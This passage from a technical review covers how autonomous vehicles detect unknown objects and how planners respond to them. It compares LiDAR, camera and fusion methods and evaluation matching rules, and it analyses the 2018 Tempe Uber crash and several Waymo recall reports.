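Training on distorted objects worked best on the detector for which Kösel and colleagues developed it. It did worse than the plain softmax score on the pillar version of that detector, and worse than ODIN on Argoverse 2, where Soum-Fontez and colleagues used the same idea with their own network. The normalising flow that had done well on KITTI accepted 86% of the unknown objects in the nuScenes test as known.

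*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026), the newest method in the table, trains a small network to map the LiDAR features of each known object to the CLIP text embedding of a sentence that gives its class, position and size. At test time, it compares a box with one stored sentence per known class and rejects the box if the best similarity, multiplied by the length of the feature vector, is too low. It needs no examples of unknown objects, real or artificial, and its results hardly change between the two detectors. That makes it the safer choice, although the evidence comes from one dataset.

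In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) still use artificial unknowns, but generate them from the scans with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern. They also correct the scores for the uneven numbers of points per class, which they say is why existing scores perform poorly on LiDAR data.

### One stage or two

HD-OOD3D compares one-stage scores, which are taken directly from the detector's output, with two-stage scores, which come from an extra trained network. These terms are unrelated to the region proposals of Faster R-CNN. HD-OOD3D's own network uses a more detailed feature map than Kösel and colleagues' network does, and it pools the features around the centre of each box to include more of the surroundings.

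Both trained networks had a lower FPR95 than any one-stage score, at 51% for HD-OOD3D and 43% for the network of Kösel and colleagues, against 62% for ODIN. But in this comparison both networks had trained on labelled examples of the 11 "unknown" classes, which the one-stage scores did not use. Soum-Fontez and colleagues also trained their network without those labels. The best version trained this way, which treats the detector's five most confident unmatched boxes in each scan as unknown, had an FPR95 of 68% and an AUROC of 81.9%, compared with 85.9% for ODIN. The second stage therefore lost its advantage without labelled unknown objects to train on.

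The researchers prefer their network to that of Kösel and colleagues, even though theirs has a higher FPR95, because its average precision for the label "known" was 99.7%, against 70.5% for the other network. The 70.5% figure is doubtful, because known objects outnumber unknown ones so heavily among the scored boxes that even random scores should give more than 90%.

### How the matching rule changes the counts

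Evaluating a 3D detector requires a rule for matching predicted boxes to objects. One rule uses 3D IoU, which measures overlap by volume rather than area. Another uses the distance between the centres of the box and the object, seen from above, and ignores size. When a detector gives an unknown object a known label, the matching rule determines whether the error is counted as a mislabelled unknown or left out.

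Suppose a detector makes three errors:

- It sees only the rear of a lorry 8 m long, 2.5 m wide and 3 m high, and puts a car-sized "car" box there (4.5 by 1.9 by 1.6 m). The centres are 1.75 m apart and the IoU is 0.23.
- It puts a "bicycle" box of the right size on a pushchair 60 cm wide, but 30 cm too far to the side. The IoU is 0.33.
- It draws two boxes on a parent who stands 1.2 m from a second pushchair, and none on the pushchair.

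The table shows which unknown object would count as having a box under each rule, assuming the parent's first box is already matched to the parent.

| Rule | Lorry | Shifted box on a pushchair | Pushchair beside the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre within 0.5 m | No | Yes | No |
| Centre within 2 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3D IoU of at least 0.5 | No | No | No |
| 3D IoU of at least 0.1 | Yes | Yes | No |

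Under a strict matching rule, a lorry labelled "car" can be scored as an object the detector ignored. Under a loose distance rule, the detector can get credit for a pushchair it never boxed. Published studies use very different thresholds. Kösel and colleagues use 0.5 m, and Soum-Fontez and colleagues use 2 m. *Towards Camera Open-set 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Scenarios* averages over 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m on nuScenes. On KITTI, it requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars but only 0.1 for unknown vans and trucks.

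The effect on real results is large. Soum-Fontez and colleagues report FPR95 and the share of unknown objects that got a matching box under several settings. Multiplying the two gives the share of unknown objects that were mislabelled. The table shows the outcomes for HD-OOD3D on Argoverse 2 as percentages of all unknown objects.

| Operating threshold | Matching distance | Mislabelled | Flagged | Ignored | AUROC |
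|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2 m | 24.4 | 14.5 | 61.1 | 84.9 |
| 0.3 | 2 m | 13.4 | 12.8 | 73.8 | 88.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 m | 4.5 | 7.2 | 88.3 | 91.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 2.5 | 5.1 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

AUROC improves with each row of the table, while the share of flagged objects falls by almost two-thirds. Raising the threshold removes the harder objects, which is enough to make a detector look better. Soum-Fontez and colleagues ask future studies to report both settings. Their flagged shares are also optimistically high because the network was trained on labelled unknown objects.

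### Training a camera detector with LiDAR

OS-Det3D, from *Towards Camera Open-set 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, uses LiDAR point clouds to create pseudo-labels for training BEVFormer, a camera-based 3D detector. Only the vehicle that records the training data needs a LiDAR scanner.

A LiDAR network first learns from the known objects how well a box fits something solid. Its objectness score $s_{obj}$ combines the error in the box's position with the error in its size and direction, and it doesn't depend on the class. The program removes boxes that overlap labelled objects and keeps the 30 with the highest scores. For each of them it calculates

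$$s = s_{obj}\,(1 - s_{fea}),$$

where $s_{fea}$ measures how strongly the camera detector's own features respond at that spot. A strong response suggests a known class, so a high $s$ means that the LiDAR network finds an object where the camera detector finds nothing familiar. The ten highest-scoring boxes become "unknown" labels for training. After training, BEVFormer uses only camera images.

In one nuScenes test, the known classes were car, bicycle, pedestrian, barrier and construction vehicle, and the unknown classes included trucks, buses, traffic cones and debris.

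| Source of the "unknown" labels | Unknown recall | Unknown AP | Average precision, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 43.1 |
| Camera features, as in OW-DETR | 1.0 | 0 | 37.1 |
| LiDAR detector without classes | 25.9 | 1.4 | 42.5 |
| OS-Det3D | 31.8 | 4.2 | 43.4 |
| Human annotators | 52.3 | 42.6 | 43.1 |

Labels from camera features were almost useless, while LiDAR labels raised recall to more than half of that achieved with human labels, without lowering precision on known classes. But an unknown AP of 4.2% means that most of the confident "unknown" boxes were wrong. The LiDAR network reached a recall of 56.4% on the same objects, so the camera detector missed many of the objects that the LiDAR network found.

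On KITTI, the LiDAR network found 74% of the unknown vans and trucks, with an unknown AP of 3.0%. The paper also reports an unknown AP of 33.2%, calculated after deleting every predicted box that overlaps a labelled known object in the test data. A vehicle on the road has no such labels, so 3.0% is the better guide to its false alarms.

### Combining camera and LiDAR

Cameras and LiDAR miss different objects, which is the usual argument for fusing them. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) checked which sensor detected each of about 400,000 labelled objects in nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo. Of the traffic cones, 16.8% were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of the trucks. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 m, a range where designers usually rely on LiDAR. All of these were known objects, but LiDAR probably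 has the same difficulty with low debris, which is about as small as a cone.

Fusing LiDAR and camera data in one network has not reliably helped with unknown objects. *DriveOSS* compares two LiDAR segmentation networks with versions that also receive camera images. Adding cameras improved accuracy on known classes by 2.1 and 13.5 points in ordinary scenes. In the scenes with unknown obstacles, which were recorded on other routes, one network gained 0.3 points and the other lost 2.7. When the energy score was used to separate unknown points from known ones, cameras raised one network's AUROC from 47% to 75% and lowered the other's from 71% to 47%. With the softmax score, cameras made one network slightly worse and the other clearly worse.

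The best method in that test, LIDO, uses LiDAR alone. At a threshold that finds 95% of the unknown points, it also flags 33% of the known ones. The unknown obstacles average about 300 points per scan, so if a scan has 100,000 known points, fewer than 1% of the flagged points belong to unknown obstacles.

Another approach keeps the two sensors' predictions separate and treats disagreement between them as a warning of an unknown object. *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark that identified such disagreement as a key indicator of how well a method recognises unknown inputs. On a road, a deer might look like a cyclist in the point cloud and like nothing familiar in the image. But Cao and colleagues' cones show that the sensors also disagree about many known objects, and these would set off the same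 warning.

OpenAD's 3D results show that fusion helps with position. But the text-prompted detector in that test was given the names of common objects, so its gain does not show that LiDAR data help to recognise an object as unknown.

### Which error LiDAR reduces

LiDAR reduces the number of unknown objects that a detector ignores if the software looks for solid objects and not just for known classes. CODA's clustering and OS-Det3D's LiDAR labels both found many objects that camera-only methods missed. Replacing the camera with LiDAR in an ordinary detector does not bring this benefit. In tests by Soum-Fontez and colleagues, such detectors placed no box near 74% to 87% of unknown objects.

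The evidence that LiDAR reduces mislabelling is much weaker. Even the best-scoring methods on nuScenes give a known label to about 37% of the unknown objects that have a box. Clustering cannot correct these labels, since a deer reported as a cyclist forms a cluster just as a real cyclist would. LiDAR does measure size accurately. When ALOOD's network received the position and dimensions of each box, its FPR95 fell from 47.7% to 37.3%. The same information changed the result by only half a point in the earlier network trained on distorted objects.

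The remaining ignored objects are mostly low, small or far away, so the scanner returns few points from them or the ground removal deletes them. Neither clustering nor a LiDAR detector is likely to find a plank lying across a motorway lane in time, so a vehicle still depends on its camera for such debris.

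## What the vehicle does with an object that has no class

A detector's output affects a vehicle only through the planner, the software that chooses its speed and path. For each object, the planner needs a position, a likely motion and an estimate of how serious a collision would be. The box gives the position. The class usually supplies most of the other information, because developers have decided in advance that cars tend to follow their lane, that pedestrians may cross it, and that hitting either is unacceptable. They have made no such decisions for an unknown object.

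### What the label on a deer changes

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and a deer is 40 m ahead in the lane to its left. The deer is 3.5 m from the centre of the vehicle's path and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. The vehicle will reach the deer in 2.9 seconds, by which time the deer will have walked 4.3 m and be in its path. If the planner predicts this, the vehicle can stop in time by braking at 2.4 m/s², which passengers would barely notice.

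A planner that doesn't predict the deer's movement reacts only once the deer enters the vehicle's two-metre-wide path. That happens after 1.7 seconds, with 17 m left, and stopping in that distance requires emergency braking at 5.7 m/s².

| Detector's output | Motion the planner expects | Cost of contact | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Car" | Drives along the left lane | That of hitting a car | Brakes hard and late |
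| "Unknown", treated as static | Stays where it is | Not defined | Brakes hard and late, if at all |
| "Unknown", with its measured speed | Keeps walking at 1.5 m/s | Not defined | Can brake gently and early |
| No box | None | None | Doesn't brake unless other software finds an obstacle |

If a detector labels a deer as a stationary car, the error matters much less when the deer is already in the vehicle's lane, because the planner would stop for either. The error is dangerous when the deer is beside the vehicle's path and about to enter it. An "unknown" label can be just as harmful if the planner treats unknown objects as fixed.

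### A coarse category for unknown objects

*Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang et al.) introduces BOUND, a detector that arranges its classes in a tree. Known classes such as "dog" are the leaves, and groups such as "animal" are the branches. When a prediction stops at a branch, BOUND has given the unknown object a coarse category, so a planner could wait for an animal and steer round a barrier.

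The training differs from that of an ordinary detector in how it treats boxes that match no label. It marks every leaf class as wrong for such a box but leaves the branches alone. An unlabelled deer in a training image therefore teaches the detector that this is not a dog or a cow, without teaching it that this is not an animal. BOUND also ties each class to its parent through the score

$$\tilde y_c = y_c \cdot (y_{p(c)})^{\alpha_c},$$

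where $y_c$ is the class's own score, $y_{p(c)}$ is its parent's, and $\alpha_c$ is a strength learned for each class. If a deer scores 0.3 for "dog" and 0.8 for "animal", and $\alpha_c$ is 1, the final score for "dog" is 0.24, so "animal" is the better answer.

A function called sparsemax computes objectness by dividing a total of 1 among the boxes in an image, and it can give a box exactly zero. For four boxes with raw scores of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives 0.53, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.03, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The zeros suit the task because most boxes lie on background, and a plausible unlabelled object isn't forced to zero with them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced sparsemax with softmax, unknown recall fell by about three points.

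The table shows the percentage of unknown objects that BOUND found and the percentage of those that it put in the right group. The last column is the product of the two, also as a percentage.

| Test | Unknown recall | Right group, among those found | Found and in the right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common benchmark, first stage | 20.9 | 29.9 | 6.2 |
| Benchmark with similar classes kept together, first stage | 22.6 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
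| LVIS, tree with 3 levels | 26.8 | 79.5 | 21.3 |
| LVIS, tree with 5 levels | 26.3 | 38.1 | 10.0 |

The second row is the closest to driving. That benchmark puts all the animals into one training stage, so the detector may have to assign a food item to a group before it has learned any food class, and its choice is then arbitrary. A driving detector trained only on vehicles and people likewise has no examples of animals or debris. The LVIS results are better because a random two-thirds of the classes were known, which left examples in most groups. A developer who wants the output "unknown animal" would therefore have to label some animals first.

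All of these tests use everyday photographs, and none includes a planner. They don't count false "unknown" boxes or unknown objects that received a known label. They also treat all wrong groups alike, even though the consequences differ. A vehicle that mistakes a barrier for an animal only waits too long, but one that mistakes a deer for debris may start to pass as the deer steps out.

### A score for driving over it and a score for hitting it

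Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VOLA*, leave out names altogether. Their model gives every pixel two ranks. Drivability runs from 0, for places the vehicle must not enter, to 6, for its own lane, with ranks in between for oncoming lanes, lanes blocked by a red light and so on. Vulnerability measures the cost of contact:

- 0: nothing to collide with
- 1: light obstacles and roadside structures
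- 2: heavy rigid structures such as walls
- 3: cars, trucks and buses
- 4: people, cyclists and animals

The model uses the internal features of Qwen3.5, a vision-language model, without generating text. Each feature covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a small network sharpens the edges using the original image. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 3,752 simulated street images, for which the simulator provides every object's class, and tested it on real photographs of objects missing from the training data, such as animals and lost cargo. The table shows the percentage of pixels on these objects that received the correct vulnerability rank. SegFormer and Mask2Former are ordinary segmentation networks trained on the same images.

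| Vulnerability rank of the object | VOLA | SegFormer | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light obstacles | 38.3 | 17.7 | 20.5 |
| 3, vehicles | 92.3 | 83.8 | 90.0 |
| 4, people and animals | 77.5 | 69.6 | 20.4 |
| Average of the three | 69.4 | 57.1 | 43.6 |

SegFormer had the best average of the four vision-only networks. VOLA's 12-point lead comes mostly from light obstacles, but even VOLA misranks more than 60% of their pixels. Mask2Former was among the strongest networks on familiar scenes but recognised only a fifth of the pixels on people and animals here.

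Only the unusual objects in the photographs are labelled, so a model that marked a shadow on empty asphalt as an obstacle would lose no points, and the test does not measure needless braking. Every trained network marked at least 97.8% of the object pixels as not drivable, but this proves little, because a network that marked the whole image that way would score 100%. The full-scene tests on simulated and Cityscapes images do penalise such errors, but only as an average over pixels of familiar scenes. The score on the photographs also counts pixels instead of objects, so one large cow nearby outweighs several distant ones.

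VOLA ranks objects by how serious it would be to hit them but does not provide their motion, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not connected it to a planner. The ranks could also mislead a planner. A wooden utility pole, for example, is a roadside structure, so it would have the same rank as a traffic cone.

Some newer driving models turn camera images directly into a path, without producing classes for a planner to use. Unfamiliar objects are evidently still a problem for them. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models in a simulator in which the model's driving changes what happens next. In scenes with uncommon vehicles, the models collided in 50% and 33% of runs. Five versions retrained on more driving data had no collisions in these scenes. However, the reported percentages are consistent with only six such scenes, and zero collisions in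 six scenes still allows a true rate of up to 39%.

### The Tempe crash

The best public record of a vehicle handling an uncertain object comes from a fatal crash. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed what the software had computed.

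The woman was not strictly an unknown object, because the system had classes for pedestrians and bicycles. But it also had a class called "other" for objects it couldn't identify, so the record shows how a real planner used an "unknown" output. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (LiDAR) | Static |
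| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds. The errors came from two rules in the software that predicted motion. When an object's label changed, the system discarded the object's past positions, so each new label made her look like something that had just appeared. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system assumed it would stay put and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. She was walking steadily across the road the whole time, and any method that kept her earlier positions would have shown this.

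The car never labelled her a pedestrian. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not account for. If the system had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it still would not have assigned her a goal there, but it could have predicted from her speed that she would cross.

The planner limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits the car needed about 42 m to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at its travelling speed. When the car was that far from the crash, the system expected a bicycle to continue along the next lane. The prediction was wrong for as long as the system's braking could have prevented the crash.

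With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the system predicted a collision and then did nothing for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to let the car check the hazard or the human operator take over. The operator was looking down, and her phone had been streaming a television show. When the delay ended, the system calculated that it couldn't avoid the collision, and its design didn't allow full braking just to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from the start of that second, with the faster brake build-up that Uber adopted later, would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

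The crash therefore involved an unstable label, lost tracking history, a bad prediction and a planning rule, as well as a distracted operator and what the NTSB called an inadequate safety culture. Either better classification or a planner that could cope with poor classification might have prevented it.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It reran the sensor data from the crash through the new version and told the NTSB that the car would have identified the victim as a pedestrian from 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers already knew this scene, so the result is weak evidence about other objects.

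### Recalls since 2024

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Several reports by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describe unusual objects or road conditions. The reports are short, and the first four discussed below give no explanation in the field for the cause of the defect.

The clearest prediction failure involved a pickup truck being towed backwards at an angle in Phoenix, partly in the lane of Waymo's cars. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (Waymo, 2024) describes how one car struck the pickup in December 2023 and a second struck it several minutes later. Waymo attributed the wrong prediction to the persistent mismatch in orientation between the pickup and the tow truck. The cars evidently detected the pickup, but the public record doesn't give the label they assigned.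 A "car" label would fit the facts, since a car normally moves in the direction it points and the pickup didn't.

In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in an alley hit a wooden utility pole that stood within the drivable area, having misjudged how much damage contact would cause. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the perception system had given the pole a low damage score and the map showed no hard road edge around it. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a safety blog's analysis, holds that the car classified the pole correctly and that the map change is only a workaround. The recall report doesn't confirm the classification. If the blog is right, a correct class was not enough, because the planner also needed an accurate estimate of the damage.

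For the largest group of collisions, the public record doesn't show whether the car failed to detect the object or detected it and responded badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven and Waymo reported nine more, all between December 2022 and December 2024 and none with injuries. Waymo attributes them to how the object "was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded" (ADS is the automated driving system). A sensor could miss a thin chain across a driveway, or the car could detect it and judge it harmless. Waymo reports that new software significantly reduced such collisions but gives no rate.

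In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, slowed, and drove into the water. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping. The failure was in planning, since the car had correctly detected the water. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely.

Two further recalls are harder to classify. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one involved cars that entered closed freeway lanes, with no reported collisions. The article doesn't establish whether the cars missed the cones and signs or misunderstood them. In the other, a car crashed after following the directions of an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, which suggests that the software lost track of the officer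 or the instruction.

| Case | Did the vehicle detect it? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian with bicycle, 2018 | Yes, 5.6 seconds before | Classification, tracking, prediction and planning |
| Towed pickup, 2023 | Yes | Prediction |
| Utility pole, 2024 | Yes | Cost of contact, and the map |
| Chains and gates, 2022 to 2024 | Not clear | Detection or response |
| Flooded lane, 2026 | Yes | Planning |
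| Closed freeway lanes | Not clear | Not clear |
| Hidden traffic officer | Yes, until hidden | Probably tracking |

None of these cases involves an animal or loose debris, the objects that detectors missed most often in the tests. This doesn't show that the vehicles handle them well, because a recall report depends on somebody noticing an event, and nobody may notice when a car runs over a small piece of cargo without reacting. The table therefore probably overstates the share of failures that happen after detection. Companies can also explain a wrong prediction from their logs more easily than they can explain a failure to detect an object at all.

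### What needless braking costs

Uber's one-second delay shows how false alarms can slow a vehicle's response to real hazards. Engineers who don't trust the detector's warnings make the planner slower to act on all of them. At 71 km/h, a vehicle travels about 20 m in one second.

A simple rule shows when braking is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged object is real and in the way, $C_h$ the cost of hitting it and $C_b$ the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice if

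$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_h}.$$

If hitting a deer is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should brake at any probability above 1%. If hitting an empty plastic bag is a tenth as bad as a needless stop, the probability would have to exceed 91%, and even then it is usually better to drive on. A plain "unknown" label covers both objects, so the planner has to use one threshold for them, which is the practical argument for BOUND's categories and VOLA's ranks. If only one in five "unknown" boxes is correct, as in the simulated streets of Bunel and colleagues, braking is worthwhile only if contact is more than four times as bad as a needless stop.

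The risk of a needless stop depends on the traffic behind. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the driver behind has to react within the time gap between them to avoid a collision. With a one-second gap, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car in front if it brakes to a halt. Gentle braking is much less risky, since one second at 2 m/s² reduces the speed by only 7 km/h. A planner can therefore slow the car a little for a doubtful object and brake harder if the evidence grows, provided it starts early enough. This approach fell short on the flooded road, where the car slowed but never braked harder.

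Even a low rate of false alarms can cause frequent needless reactions. A detector that processes ten images a second and puts one false "unknown" box in the vehicle's path per 10,000 images would cause one about every 14 km at 50 km/h. Requiring the box to appear in three images in a row would remove isolated errors but delay the vehicle's reaction by a few metres of travel. It wouldn't remove a false box caused by a tree's shadow, which looks much the same in each image.

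There is little public evidence on how often this happens on the road. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Needless braking could explain that pattern, but the NTSB's summary has no information on whether the test cars had braked or why. The test car hit something in only two cases, and in one of them it struck a bent bollard that leaned into its lane.

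After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake to soften an unavoidable impact. The company told the NTSB that these changes caused no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. At the time it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, having restarted on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the same car would need more than three times the distance to stop at 72 km/h, the limit on the road in Tempe. It would have to react to objects much farther away, which appear smaller in the image and return fewer laser points.
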